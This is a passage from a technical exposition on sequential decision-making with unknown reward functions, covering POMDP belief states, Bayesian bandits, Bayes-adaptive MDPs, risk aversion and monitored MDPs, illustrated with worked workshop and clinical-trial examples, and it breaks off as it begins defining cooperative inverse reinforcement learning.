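where p₀ gives the starting probabilities of the ordinary states. In the POMDP, each transition has one more factor, which is 1 if θ stays the same and 0 if it changes. Sequences in which θ changes therefore have probability 0, and all others have the same probability as before. The reward at each step is also the same, because R((s, θ), a) equals R(s, a; θ) by definition. Multiplying each sequence's discounted total reward by its probability and adding up gives the same expected value in both problems. A policy that is best in one is therefore best in the other. (If the problem never ends, bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1 keep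 the totals finite.)

The argument also holds for each θ separately. Suppose the owner makes A first, repeats it if it pays 10 and switches to B if it pays 0. This policy earns 20 under θ1 and 8 under θ2 in both problems, whatever her prior. She needs the prior only to average the two totals, which gives 14 when θ1 and θ2 each have probability 1/2.

The proof depends on hiding θ from the policy. An owner who knew θ would make A twice under θ1 and B twice under θ2, for an average of 18. A programmer who gave the policy the whole augmented state as input would solve this easier problem by mistake.

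### The ordinary state and the belief are enough

A history grows with every step, but the decision maker does not need all of it. She can replace it with the pair (s, b), where b is her current belief about θ. After action a and feedback y, Bayes' rule gives

b′(θ) = F(y | s, a; θ) b(θ) ÷ N

where N makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) would multiply every candidate by the same number, so it cancels. The decision maker's own choice of action cancels too, because her policy cannot depend on θ except through the history. (Another person's action can be evidence if that person knows θ.)

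The pair (s, b) is a sufficient statistic, meaning that the rest of the history cannot improve her decisions. Her expected immediate reward for action a is Σ b(θ) R(s, a; θ), and the probability that she next sees s′ and y is P(s′ | s, a) × Σ b(θ) F(y | s, a; θ). Both depend on the history only through s and b, and her new belief follows from the update formula. So (s, b) has the Markov property, and two histories that end in the same pair have the same best continuation.

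This is an instance of a general result about POMDPs. Reisinger and Tam (2023), in *Markov decision processes with observation costs*, state that in finite problems every policy on beliefs gives a policy on histories with the same action probabilities, and that the optimal values are equal. *Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) proves a similar result for a model with a visible variable and a hidden state, where the visible variable and the belief together determine the best choice.

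The Bellman equation for the enlarged problem is

V\*(s, b) = maxₐ [ Σ b(θ) R(s, a; θ) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) F(y | s, a; b) V\*(s′, b′) ]

The first sum runs over θ and the second over s′ and y. F(y | s, a; b) is short for Σ b(θ) F(y | s, a; θ), the probability of the feedback given the current belief. An action can be valuable because it earns a reward now, leads to a good ordinary state, or produces feedback that leads to a belief that allows better choices later. The equation measures all three in units of reward, so it needs no separate bonus for learning.

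In the workshop, let b be the probability of θ1. With one week left, A is worth 10b, B is worth 8(1 − b) and C is worth 6. The owner should make B if b is below 0.25, A if b is above 0.6, and C in between.

Suppose two weeks are left and the owner can see the payments. Making A or B first reveals θ. Starting with A is worth 20 under θ1 and 8 under θ2, or 8 + 12b on average. Starting with B is worth 10 under θ1 and 16 under θ2, or 16 − 6b on average. Starting with C reveals nothing, so it is worth 6 plus the best one-week value. At b = 1/2, starting with A, B or C is worth 14, 13 or 12, respectively. The owner should never start with C. She should start with A if b is above 4/9 and with B if it is below.

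Each plan's value is a linear function of b. The best value at each b is given by the highest of these lines, so its graph consists of straight pieces and bends only upwards. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe the same property for finite-horizon POMDPs, where a finite set of such linear functions represents the value function.

A decision maker who just plans with her latest belief can do worse. *A model for system uncertainty in reinforcement learning* (Murray and Palladino, 2018) studies an agent that always chooses the best plan for its current belief about how the world moves, and updates that belief from what it observes near its current position. It ignores that its actions affect what it will learn. A workshop owner who planned this way would start with C, learn nothing, make C again and earn 12, which is 2 less than she could expect by starting with A.

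### A bandit in which the belief is the whole state

In a bandit problem, the decision maker repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms. No ordinary state changes between choices, so her belief is the only state she needs. Suppose there are two arms, and each gives a reward of 1 with its own fixed but unknown probability and 0 otherwise. The reward parameter is the pair of probabilities (p₁, p₂).

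The Beta distribution is a convenient prior for an unknown probability. It has two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α ÷ (α + β). Each success raises α by 1, and each failure raises β by 1. Beta(1, 1) treats all probabilities from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If both arms start with independent Beta(1, 1) priors, the belief always consists of four numbers.

Suppose the decision maker has three pulls and no discounting. By symmetry, she can begin with arm 1, which succeeds with probability 1/2. A success changes her belief about that arm to Beta(2, 1), with a mean of 2/3, and a failure changes it to Beta(1, 2), with a mean of 1/3. To choose her second pull, she works backwards from the third.

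After a success, pulling arm 1 again has an expected immediate reward of 2/3. If it succeeds again, its mean rises to 3/4. If it fails, the mean falls to 1/2, which is also the mean of arm 2. The last two pulls are therefore worth 2/3 + (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 4/3. The other cases work the same way:

| First pull of arm 1 | Value of pulling arm 1 next | Value of pulling arm 2 next |
|---|---|---|
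| Success | 4/3 | 7/6 |
| Failure | 5/6 | 1 |

She should stay with arm 1 after a success and switch after a failure. Her expected total reward is then 1/2 + (1/2 × 4/3) + (1/2 × 1) = 5/3, compared with 3/2 if she could not learn from the results. Berry proved in *A Bernoulli Two-armed Bandit* (1972) that staying after a success is optimal for two independent arms of this kind when the aim is to maximise the expected number of successes.

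In this example she always pulls the arm with the higher mean, but that changes if she knows that arm 2 succeeds with probability 0.55. With two pulls left, pulling the known arm twice is worth 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10. Trying the unknown arm first is worth 0.5 + (0.5 × 2/3) + (0.5 × 0.55), or about 1.108, because she can repeat it after a success and return to the known arm after a failure. With three pulls, the best plan is worth 1.725, compared with 1.65 for pulling the known arm every time. The unknown arm has a lower mean, but its results can improve her later choices.

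In the bandit, the belief can also leave out much of the history. A success followed by a failure on arm 1 leads to the same belief as a failure followed by a success. With two unknown arms, ten pulls can produce 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 different sequences of arms and results, but only 286 different sets of success and failure counts for the two arms.

*Contributions to the "Two-Armed Bandit" Problem* (Feldman, 1962) studies a case in which the belief is a single number. The decision maker knows the two probability distributions of the results but not which arm has which. Her belief is the probability that arm A has the first distribution, just as the workshop owner's belief is the probability of θ1.

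### Which rewards the decision maker sees

In a POMDP, the reward function scores the decision maker's actions and the observation function determines what she sees, so a reward can count towards her total without appearing among her observations. Under the definition in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011), an action depends only on past observations and actions. If the modeler leaves the customer's payment out of the observations, the owner's plan cannot depend on it.

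In an ordinary MDP this omission is harmless, because the decision maker can compute the average reward from the state, the action and the known reward function. But when θ is unknown, a reward can be evidence about θ, so omitting it can change the best plan.

Papers differ on whether the decision maker observes the reward. *Sublinear Regret for Learning POMDPs* (2021) notes that decision makers in POMDPs usually neither observe the realised reward nor use it to choose actions. The paper assumes a known reward function but adds that its method could learn one from past rewards if they are observed. By contrast, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues include each reward in the history from which the agent learns. In *Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, the controller sees the random reward, but an outside analyst trying to explain the controller's choices does not.

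Feldman's problem shows why scores and observations need separate definitions. The decision maker loses 1 whenever she chooses the arm with the second distribution, but she observes only a random result from the arm she chose. If she also saw the loss, she would know which arm was which after one try.

For the workshop, with a prior of 1/2 on each valuation, the possibilities are:

| What the owner sees after week 1 | Best plan | Expected total |
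|---|---|---|
| The payment, always | A, then A or B depending on the payment | 14 |
| Nothing | C in both weeks | 12 |
| The payment, if she pays a price k below 2 | A, pay to look, then A or B | 14 − k |
| The payment, if she pays a price k above 2 | C in both weeks | 12 |

An owner might not see any payments during the contract because her accountant adds them up only after it ends. She still earns what the customer pays, but she can't use the payments to choose the second product. If she has no other feedback either, she can plan with the average payments of 5, 4 and 6.

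We can model a price for feedback by adding a choice of whether to look, subtracting the price from the reward if the controller looks, and letting the observation depend on that choice. Reisinger and Tam do this for an MDP whose state is visible only to a controller who pays. If she doesn't pay, she has to keep her previous action, and the reward for that step is "locked in" without her seeing it. In one of their applications, HIV treatment, a doctor has to decide when to test as well as how to treat. Their reward function is known and the ordinary state is hidden, but the same method works for a hidden θ.

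Their controller gets information before she acts, whereas the workshop owner gets it only after the first sale. With no other feedback, the owner would pay up to 6 to learn the customer's valuation before week 1, because she would then earn 18 on average. After week 1, the information is worth at most 2 to her, because she can use it for only one more product and has to give up C in the first week to get it.

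Tec and colleagues give an example from clinical trials in which every observation costs money. A drug's response rate is either θ1 or θ2, with equal prior probabilities. The investigator can test another group of patients at a cost of 1, or stop and report one of the two rates. A wrong report costs 100. The reward for a report depends on θ, but she does not find out whether the report was wrong in time to act on it. Suppose the two rates are 0.4 and 0.6 and each group is one patient. Reporting immediately has an expected cost of 50. Testing one patient and then reporting the rate that the result favours has a 40% chance of error, so the expected cost is 1 + 40 = 41. The test lowers the expected cost even though its result earns her nothing directly.

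### When the transitions are unknown too

θ can describe more than rewards. If the decision maker does not know the transition probabilities, she can include them in θ and write P(s′ | s, a; θ). Transitions of the ordinary state then also provide evidence about θ, because the transition probability no longer cancels from Bayes' rule.

The best-known model of this kind is the Bayes-adaptive MDP, which Ghavamzadeh and colleagues credit to Michael Duff. It stores the belief about transitions as a table of counts, φ, with a positive number for each combination of state, action and possible next state. These numbers start at values that express the prior, and each observed transition adds 1 to the matching entry. The prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes.

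The state of the enlarged problem is the pair (s, φ), which Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call a hyper-state. The probability of moving from s to s′ after action a is

φ(s, a, s′) ÷ Σ φ(s, a, s″)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s″. The new table is certain once the next state is known, since exactly one entry rises by 1. The model is therefore an ordinary MDP on hyper-states, and its rewards are the same as before if the reward function is known.

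Ghavamzadeh and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of five states. One action moves the agent to the right with probability 0.8 and sends it back to the start with probability 0.2. The other action reverses these probabilities. The largest reward, 10, is at the far end. Suppose an agent that doesn't know the probabilities begins with counts of 1 for "right" and 1 for "back" in the first state. After trying the first action there four times and moving right three times, it has counts of 4 and 2, so it predicts a move to the right with probability 2/3. An agent that can see its state always knows its counts. If the ordinary state is also hidden, the agent may not know which count to raise, so it needs a belief over many possible tables of counts.

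When rewards are unknown, one adds a prior over the reward function to the hyper-state. The simplest choice is a Beta prior for each state-action pair whose reward is 0 or 1, as in the bandit. A Dirichlet prior covers rewards that can take any of a finite set of values. For real-valued rewards, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe a normal distribution with an unknown mean and standard deviation, and warn that a uniform prior on the standard deviation could make the belief converge to a standard deviation of zero.

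They also note that researchers commonly treat the unknown parameters as independent. This assumption makes the counts easy to update, but a workshop owner with independent beliefs about the products could no longer use the payment for A to predict the payment for B.

The belief can also be about the ordinary hidden state s alone. In *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters*, each candidate θ defines a separate POMDP with its own transition probabilities, observation probabilities and belief-MDP, though all the candidates share one reward function. A decision maker who wants to plan for what she will learn about θ needs a joint belief about s and θ.

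### Reward functions that change

The customer's taste might change during the contract. If the owner knows the probabilities of each change, she can replace the rule that θ stays the same with a Markov chain K(θ′ | θ). The augmented state (s, θ) then moves to (s′, θ′) with probability P(s′ | s, a) × K(θ′ | θ). If the feedback concerns the reward she has just earned, her new belief is

b′(θ′) = Σ K(θ′ | θ) F(y | s, a; θ) b(θ) ÷ N

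where the sum runs over θ. She first learns about the old θ from the feedback and then allows for the chance that it has changed.

Suppose the customer switches between θ1 and θ2 with probability 0.1 after the first week. If A pays 10, the owner's belief in θ1 for the second week is 0.9 instead of 1, and making A again is worth 9. If A pays 0, switching to B is worth 7.2. Starting with A is then worth 5 + (9 + 7.2) ÷ 2 = 13.1, still more than the 12 from making C twice. If the probability of a switch is 0.3, starting with A is worth only 11.5, and she should make C in both weeks because what she would learn from the first payment is too unreliable to justify giving up C.

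The hidden part of the state can also change in response to events. In *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022), the hidden part is the internal state u of a reward machine. The agent sees the ordinary state s but cannot reliably tell which events have occurred, so the paper formulates a POMDP whose states are pairs (s, u) and whose observations are s alone.

If the owner does not know the probability of a switch, she can add it to θ as another fixed unknown. She then needs a prior for it, and she can learn from the payments how often tastes change as well as what the customer currently likes.

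### Why an adversary does not fit

An adversary chooses rewards to hurt the decision maker. Suppose the customer waits until the owner has made a product and then chooses the row of the table with the lower payment. He pays 0 for A by claiming θ2, 0 for B by claiming θ1, and 6 for C. An owner who assumes a fixed θ starts with A, receives 0, becomes certain of θ2, makes B and receives 0 again. She could have earned 12 by making C twice.

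She applied Bayes' rule correctly, but her model gave probability 0 to what the customer did. Changing the prior over θ1 and θ2 would not help, because no fixed row describes his behaviour. A Markov chain for θ would not describe it either, since his choice of row depends on her product.

If the owner knows the customer's rule, or can list several possible rules and give each a prior probability, she can still use the construction. For example, she can add a third candidate, the rule "choose the row that pays less", which leads to payments of 0, 0 and 6. However, a real adversary may choose his rule after working out her policy. The problem is then a game, because the probability of each rule depends on the policy she is trying to evaluate, and no prior fixed in advance applies to all her policies.

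Randomising can help in such a game, but a decision maker who maximises expected utility has no good reason to randomise, as Tec and colleagues point out. Suppose the owner can make only A or B, and the customer knows her probabilities but must choose a row before seeing the product. If she makes either product for certain, he can choose a row that earns her 0. If she makes A with probability 4/9 and B with probability 5/9, she earns 40/9 (about 4.4) on average, whichever row he chooses.

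### From adaptive processes to Bayes-adaptive MDPs

Planning with a belief as part of the state is about as old as the mathematics of sequential decisions. Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming, applied it to a bandit problem in 1956. Bellman and Kalaba gave a more general account in *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes* (1959). They distinguish processes with known effects, processes with known probabilities, and "second-level" processes, in which the probability distributions are "fixed, but unknown".

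For second-level processes, Bellman and Kalaba combine the physical state with what they call an "information pattern", the current estimate of the unknown distribution. After each decision, the decision maker observes the new physical state and revises the information pattern by a known rule. Bellman and Kalaba write the best value as a function of both and derive a recursive equation for it, as in the Bellman equation on (s, b).

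This equation was hard to use for computation because one of its arguments was a function. Bellman and Kalaba therefore assume that the distribution has a known form with unknown parameters, so that a few numbers can represent the information pattern. In their example, a controller tries to keep a quantity u near zero. At each step, u becomes au + r + v, where a is a known constant, v is the controller's correction and r is a random shock of 1 or 0 with unknown probabilities. Since the controller sees u and knows v, it can work out each r. After m shocks of 1 and n shocks of 0, the problem depends only on u, m, n and the time left.

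The cost function in this example is known, and the uncertainty is about how the system moves. But Bellman and Kalaba's list of what a decision maker may not know includes the effects of her decisions and even "the over-all purpose of the process". They also let the final score depend on the information pattern, so their framework allows for problems where knowledge is valuable for its own sake.

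In the Soviet Union, Alexander Feldbaum developed dual control around the same time. The name refers to the two purposes of a control signal, which are to steer a system and to reveal how it works. Murray and Palladino say that work in this and related fields of control tends to focus on restricted settings such as linear problems.

The theory of hidden states developed alongside this work. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues cite Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965) as an early source for POMDPs. Åström studied a hidden state with known probabilities, whereas dual control dealt with unknown parameters. Treating the parameters as hidden states makes the two problems the same. J. J. Martin's book *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* (1967) developed the Bayesian treatment of Markov decision problems with unknown transition probabilities.

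Reinforcement learning researchers later returned to the subject. *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* (Duff and Barto, 1996) proposed using bandits to approximate the best way to learn in an MDP, because an exact solution generally takes too much computation. Duff's doctoral dissertation, *Optimal learning* (2002), was about computational procedures for Bayes-adaptive MDPs. By then, a smaller group of papers had begun to treat the reward function as unknown too. The earliest that Ghavamzadeh and colleagues list is from 1999.

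## When the average reward function is enough

If the workshop owner sees no payments during the contract, her best plan is to make C twice, because C has the highest average payment. She can find this plan without modeling beliefs or hidden states. A general theorem justifies this shortcut, and its conditions show when a decision maker needs the augmented state.

### The theorem

Suppose that

- the decision maker gets no feedback about θ before her last choice;
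- the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) do not depend on θ;
- she maximises her expected total reward, with or without discounting.

The mean reward function averages the candidates with the prior:

R̄(s, a) = Σ b₀(θ) R(s, a; θ)

Under these conditions, any policy that is optimal for the ordinary MDP with reward function R̄ is also optimal when θ is unknown.

To prove this, take any policy and write dₜ(s, a) for the probability that the decision maker is in state s and takes action a at step t. This probability is the same for every θ, because θ affects neither what she sees nor how the state moves. Her expected total reward is therefore

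Σ b₀(θ) [ Σ γᵗ dₜ(s, a) R(s, a; θ) ] = Σ γᵗ dₜ(s, a) R̄(s, a)

The outer sum on the left runs over θ, and the other sums run over steps, states and actions. The right-hand side is the policy's value in the MDP with the mean reward function. Each policy has the same value in both problems, so both have the same best policies.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proves a version of this for a program that watches an expert, infers a probability distribution over the expert's possible reward functions, and then acts. The values of a policy from each starting state form the vector (I − γT)⁻¹R, where T holds the transition probabilities under the policy and R the rewards. The matrix (I − γT)⁻¹ gives the discounted number of visits to each state. It does not depend on R, so a policy's average value over the possible reward functions equals its value under the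 average reward function. The program can therefore draw many reward functions from its distribution, average them, and solve a single MDP with the result.

Their theorem also includes the stronger, false claim that the policy for the mean reward minimises the expected p-norm loss for every p. This loss is the p-norm of the gaps between the best possible value and the policy's value at each starting state. The claim holds for p = 1, where the norm adds up the gaps, but it can fail for p = 2. Suppose there are two equally likely reward functions and two starting states. The policy for the mean reward has gaps of 10 and 0 under the first reward function and 0 and 10 under the second. Another policy has gaps of 10 and 11 under the first and none under the second. For p = 1, the expected losses are 10 and 10.5, so the first policy is better. For p = 2, they are 10 and √(10² + 11²) ÷ 2, or about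 7.4, so the second policy is better. The result about expected total reward is unaffected.

The mean reward function may not match any of the candidates. In the workshop, the mean rewards are 5 for A, 4 for B and 6 for C, which match neither customer's. C has the highest mean reward, although it is not the best product for either customer. Planning for the most likely candidate is a different method and can do worse. If the owner gives θ1 a probability of 0.55, this method chooses A, which earns 5.5 a week on average, while C earns 6.

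*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) extends the result to a robot that first learns from a person and then works alone. In the paper's example, *p* paperclips and *q* staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q to the person, and the robot starts with a uniform prior on θ between 0 and 1. It sees her make two staples, which she does only if θ is below 1/3. The robot's belief is now uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. It can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. At θ = 1/6 these are worth 75, 15 and 50, so it makes 90 staples.

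Under their theorem, the robot should act on the mean θ. In the example, this is the same as acting on the mean reward function because the reward is linear in θ. In general, one has to average the rewards, not the parameter. Suppose θ is the best dose of a drug, equally likely to be 1, 2 or 6, and the cost of giving dose u is |u − θ|. The mean of θ is 3, but a dose of 3 has an expected cost of 2, while a dose of 2 has an expected cost of 5/3.

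The theorem still holds if θ changes over time, provided the decision maker's actions and the ordinary state don't affect the changes. She then needs a separate mean reward function for each step. For example, suppose the owner gives θ1 a probability of 0.65 in week 1, and the customer's taste switches with probability 0.3 before week 2. The probability of θ1 in week 2 is 0.65 × 0.7 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.56. A is worth 6.5 in week 1 and 5.6 in week 2, so without feedback her best plan is A and then C.

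### Feedback and the value of a question

If the owner sees the first payment before she chooses the second product, the mean reward function no longer gives the best plan. Using it, she would still choose C twice, for a total of 12, but starting with A is worth 14 and starting with B is worth 13.

The value of information is the amount by which it raises the expected total under the best plan, and so the most she should pay for it. Suppose she can also ask the customer a question before week 1 that reveals θ, which raises her average total to 18:

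| | Payments unseen | Payments seen |
|---|---|---|
| Without the question | 12 | 14 |
| With the question | 18 | 18 |
| Value of the question | 6 | 4 |

Asking the question is worth less if she will see the payments, because she would learn the same thing from the first one a week later. Seeing the payments is worth nothing once she has asked.

These values also depend on her prior. If she gives θ1 a probability of 0.9, she already has a good idea of what to make, so the question is worth only 1.6 if she doesn't see the payments and 0.8 if she does. If she is certain of θ1, the question is worth nothing.

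Real answers are less reliable, so suppose the customer's answer is correct with probability 0.8, whichever row is true, and the owner starts from a prior of 1/2. If she doesn't see the payments, she makes A twice when the answer points to θ1, which is worth 16, and B twice when it points to θ2, which is worth 12.8. The average is 14.4, so the question is worth 2.4. If she sees the payments, the question is worth 2.2.

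If the answer is correct with probability 0.6, her belief in θ1 becomes either 0.6 or 0.4. If she can't see the payments, C is still at least as good as the alternatives at both beliefs, so the question is worth nothing. If she can see them, the question is worth 0.4, because she should start with A if her belief is 0.6 and with B if it is 0.4. Seeing the payments therefore lowers the value of a reliable answer but raises the value of this unreliable one.

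The mean reward function can therefore be enough even when there is feedback. Feedback matters only if some possible observation would change her later choices. In a one-week contract, for example, she sees the payment after she has made her only choice.

The difference can be large in the clinical trial described by Tec and colleagues, where each test costs 1 and a wrong report costs 100. An investigator who planned with average costs would report without testing, at an expected cost of 50. If the rates are 0.4 and 0.6 and the number of patients is unlimited, the best rule is to continue testing until successes and failures differ by 4. This takes about 13.4 patients on average and leaves a 16.5% chance of a wrong report, so the expected cost is about 29.9.

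### Transitions that depend on θ

Suppose the workshop can spend the first week applying for a stall at a fair and the second week selling there. In a town that likes the workshop's style (θ1), the organisers accept the application with probability 0.9 and visitors pay 10. In a town that does not (θ2), the organisers accept with probability 0.1 and visitors pay 0. If the organisers reject the application, the workshop earns nothing. Instead of applying, the owner can take a small order worth 3. She thinks the two kinds of town are equally likely.

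On average, the organisers accept with probability 0.5 and visitors pay 5. Multiplying these averages values applying at 2.5, so an owner who planned with them would take the small order. But applying is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 in the first kind of town and 0 in the second, which averages 4.5. Multiplying the averages gives too low a value because it ignores that acceptance is more likely in the towns where visitors pay more.

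The augmented model gets the right answer because being accepted is evidence about the town. An owner with a stall should give θ1 a probability of 0.9, so she should expect to earn 9 at the fair. Multiplying by the 0.5 chance of acceptance gives 4.5. She has no choices left once she has a stall, but she needs the updated belief to work out in advance what a stall would be worth.

The averages can also overstate the value of applying. If the town that pays 10 is the one that accepts with probability 0.1, applying is worth only 0.5, but the averages still give 2.5. An owner who relied on the averages would turn down a small order worth 2.

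Using average transition probabilities can give the wrong expected reward even when the reward function is known. Suppose a stall is certain to earn 10, but the owner needs approval from both the organisers and the town council. There are two equally likely kinds of town. Each body approves independently with probability 0.9 in one kind and 0.1 in the other. Her chance of getting both approvals is (0.81 + 0.01) ÷ 2 = 0.41, but multiplying the average probabilities gives 0.25. The first approval makes the second more likely because it is evidence that she is in a favourable town.

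### Risk aversion

The theorem's proof depends on adding up rewards and taking the average. A risk-averse decision maker maximises the average of a concave function of her total reward, such as its square root, so she prefers a guaranteed 10 to an even chance of 0 or 20.

Suppose the owner doesn't see the payments and gives θ1 a probability of 0.7. The mean payments are 7 for A, 2.4 for B and 6 for C, so the mean reward function recommends A twice. If her utility is the square root of her total, she should do something else:

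| Plan | Total under θ1 | Total under θ2 | Expected total | Expected square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A twice | 20 | 0 | 14 | 3.13 |
| C twice | 12 | 12 | 12 | 3.46 |
| A and C | 16 | 6 | 13 | 3.53 |

The best plan is to make A in one week and C in the other. The customer's valuation is the same in both weeks, so if A fails in one week, it would fail in the other too. The mean reward function gives A's average payment but leaves out this connection. Taking the square root of each payment before averaging does not help either. It gives A a weekly value of 2.21 and C a weekly value of 2.45, so C would be chosen for both weeks.

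The owner can no longer choose the second product from her belief alone. After week 1 her belief in θ1 is 0.7 whatever she made, because she has seen no payment. But she should make C if she made A first, and A if she made C first. She therefore has to keep a running total for each candidate. After she makes A, the totals are 10 under θ1 and 0 under θ2. This is like tracking a safety budget, except that she doesn't know which total is real.

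Laschos, Seidel and Obermayer (2019), in *Multivariate Utility Optimization*, explain that for POMDPs in general, the belief is sufficient when the objective is an ordinary expected total, because expectation is linear, but with other utilities of the total the controller also needs information about accumulated cost. It is common to assume that the controller can observe the cost as it accumulates. Without that assumption, one general method uses a joint probability distribution over the hidden state and the accumulated cost. For utilities that are sums of exponential functions, Laschos and colleagues propose a smaller state with one probability distribution for each exponential.

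In *Risk Filtering and Risk-Averse Control of Markovian Systems Subject to Model Uncertainty*, Bielecki, Cialenco and Ruszczyński (2022) study a controller who never sees the cost. In their main example, a doctor gives a series of patients a drug whose best dose, θ, is unknown. After each dose she sees only whether the patient had a toxic reaction, whose probability depends on the dose and on θ. The cost of a dose u could be |u − θ|.

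Functions called risk filters measure risk by turning the possible future costs and the current probabilities into a single number. One example is the entropic risk measure, (1/κ) ln E[exp(κ × cost)], where a larger κ gives more weight to high costs. As κ approaches 0, the measure approaches the expected cost.

Suppose the doctor has to recommend one final dose, from 1 to 5, and thinks the best dose is 1 with probability 0.8 and 5 with probability 0.2. Doses of 4 and 5 are worse than the others on both measures, which leaves:

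| Dose | Cost if θ = 1 | Cost if θ = 5 | Expected cost | Entropic risk, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.8 | 2.46 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.00 |

A doctor who minimised the expected cost would choose dose 1, but one who used the entropic measure would choose dose 2.

Bielecki and colleagues require risk filters to be consistent across parameters. If one set of costs is no riskier than another for every value of θ, it must be no riskier overall, given the same probabilities for θ. They prove that risk can then be calculated in two stages, first with θ fixed and then across the values of θ. They also prove that a backward recursion on the observed state and the belief about θ gives an optimal policy for minimising expected total cost. The recursion uses the average cost at each step under the current belief, so the doctor can plan without ever seeing the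 actual cost.

A similar recursion on the state and the belief does not in general solve the problem with the entropic measure, although Bielecki and colleagues state that it does. Suppose the doctor treats two patients, the only available doses are 1 and 5, each is equally likely to be the best dose, and the reactions reveal nothing about θ. Giving both patients the same dose has a total cost of 0 or 8, so with κ = 1 its entropic risk is about 7.3. Giving one patient a dose of 1 and the other a dose of 5 has a certain total cost of 4, so its risk is 4. The recursion treats the two patients' costs as independent and assigns both plans a risk of about 6.65, so it gives the doctor no reason to vary the dose.

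The recursion fails because the cost of the first dose is still unknown when she chooses the second, and both costs depend on the same θ. She can correct for this by multiplying the probability of each θ by exp(κ × the cost so far under that θ) and rescaling. If she gives the first patient dose 1, the weight on θ = 5 rises from 0.5 to about 0.98, and the corrected calculation yields dose 5 for the second patient. This weight combines her belief, which is still 0.5, with how much worse a further high cost would be if the first dose was already wrong. Laschos and colleagues cite earlier work that handles exponential utilities by replacing the belief with an "information state" of this general kind.

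The unknown parameter can even be the decision maker's attitude to risk. Bielecki and colleagues sketch a case in which an automated investment adviser serves a client whose risk aversion is unknown. At each step, the client reports whether she is happy with her investments. The adviser can then treat her risk aversion as part of θ and her reports as feedback.

### Rewards that are visible only sometimes, or at a price

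In many problems, whether the agent sees a reward depends on its actions. Research on monitored MDPs, developed since 2024, models this by adding a second process, called the monitor, to an ordinary MDP. The monitor has its own state, actions and rewards, and determines what the agent sees of the ordinary reward. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) mentions a battery-powered measuring device and a human expert who may be elsewhere, so the monitor's state could include the battery's charge or the expert's location. If the monitor shows nothing, the agent receives a symbol meaning "unobservable reward" instead of a number.

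The ordinary reward counts whether or not the agent sees it. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a supervisor who scores an agent's work and then leaves the room. The agent no longer receives scores, but its task is the same because the supervisor would give the same scores if present.

One example in *Beyond Optimism* is a row of cells with a reward at the right-hand end and a button that turns monitoring on and off. The agent is penalized while monitoring is on. The best policy for an agent that knows the rewards is to walk to the right-hand end with monitoring off and collect a reward it cannot see. But an agent that does not know the rewards has to press the button first, even though pressing it is a bad action under the policy it is trying to learn.

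The workshop has the same structure if the owner must pay k to see a payment. In a contract of T weeks with a prior of 1/2, never looking is worth 6T, because she makes C every week. If she makes A in week 1 and pays to look, she earns 5 on average that week and 9 in each later week, so her expected total is 5 + 9(T − 1) − k. Looking is better if k is less than 3T − 4, which is 2 for a two-week contract and 26 for a ten-week contract. She should look at most once, because one payment for A reveals θ and θ never changes.

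Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which the agent sees a reward only when it asks. *Beyond Optimism* represents this with a monitor action called ASK. If the agent has a prior, the Bellman equation on the ordinary state and the belief determines when asking is worth the price, as it does for the workshop owner. If the monitor has its own changing state, such as a battery's charge, that state becomes part of the ordinary state.

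Sometimes an agent can never observe a particular reward, whatever it does. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* describes an agent that can go left, up or right. Up leads to gold and right leads to a snake. Left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent never sees which. An agent that assumed unknown rewards were high could go left forever, because nothing it observed would lower its estimate. The paper's agent assumes the worst after enough attempts and goes up, which is the best policy in the worst case compatible with what it can observe.

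With a prior, the agent can use the mean reward for left instead. Suppose the gold is worth 5, the chest 10 and the snake −10. If p is the probability of the chest, going left is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) on average, which is more than 5 if p is above 0.75. At p = 0.9, going left is worth 8 on average, but the cautious agent still goes up. The cautious agent's rule needs no prior, which is an advantage if nobody has good grounds for choosing p.

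*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem "hopeless" if every policy is optimal for some reward function that the agent cannot rule out. Its example is a problem in which rewards are never observable. The agent then cannot learn from experience which policy is best. But if the agent has a prior and gets no other evidence about θ, and the theorem's other two conditions hold, the problem is an ordinary MDP with the mean reward function. The agent can therefore find a policy that is best given its prior, though it will never learn how well that policy does.

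In many problems, the agent can see the rewards for some actions but not others. The same paper calls it too restrictive to require an agent to observe the reward for every combination of state and action, and studies how agents can generalise from the rewards they do see. If the agent has a prior, how far it can generalise depends on how the prior relates the rewards of different actions. Suppose the workshop owner can see payments for A but never for B. With her original two rows, she should switch to B if A pays 0, and starting with A is still worth 14. If she instead thinks that A and B each succeed independently with probability 1/2, she learns nothing about B when A pays 0, and she should switch to C. Starting with A is then worth 5 + (10 + 6) ÷ 2 = 13.

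## A second party who knows the reward function

So far the workshop owner has learned about θ from payments and from answers of a fixed reliability. In both cases a known rule gives the probability of the feedback under each θ. But the customer knows his own valuation, and if he wants the owner to make the right product, he may choose his actions partly to inform her. The probability of each action then depends on how he expects her to interpret it, and her interpretation depends on what she expects him to do.

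In an assistance game, two players receive the same reward, but only one of them knows the reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their version cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from the behaviour of someone who acts as if nobody were learning from her, whereas in CIRL the player who knows the reward function can take the learner into account.

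A CIRL game has a human H and a robot R, and consists of

- a set of states S;
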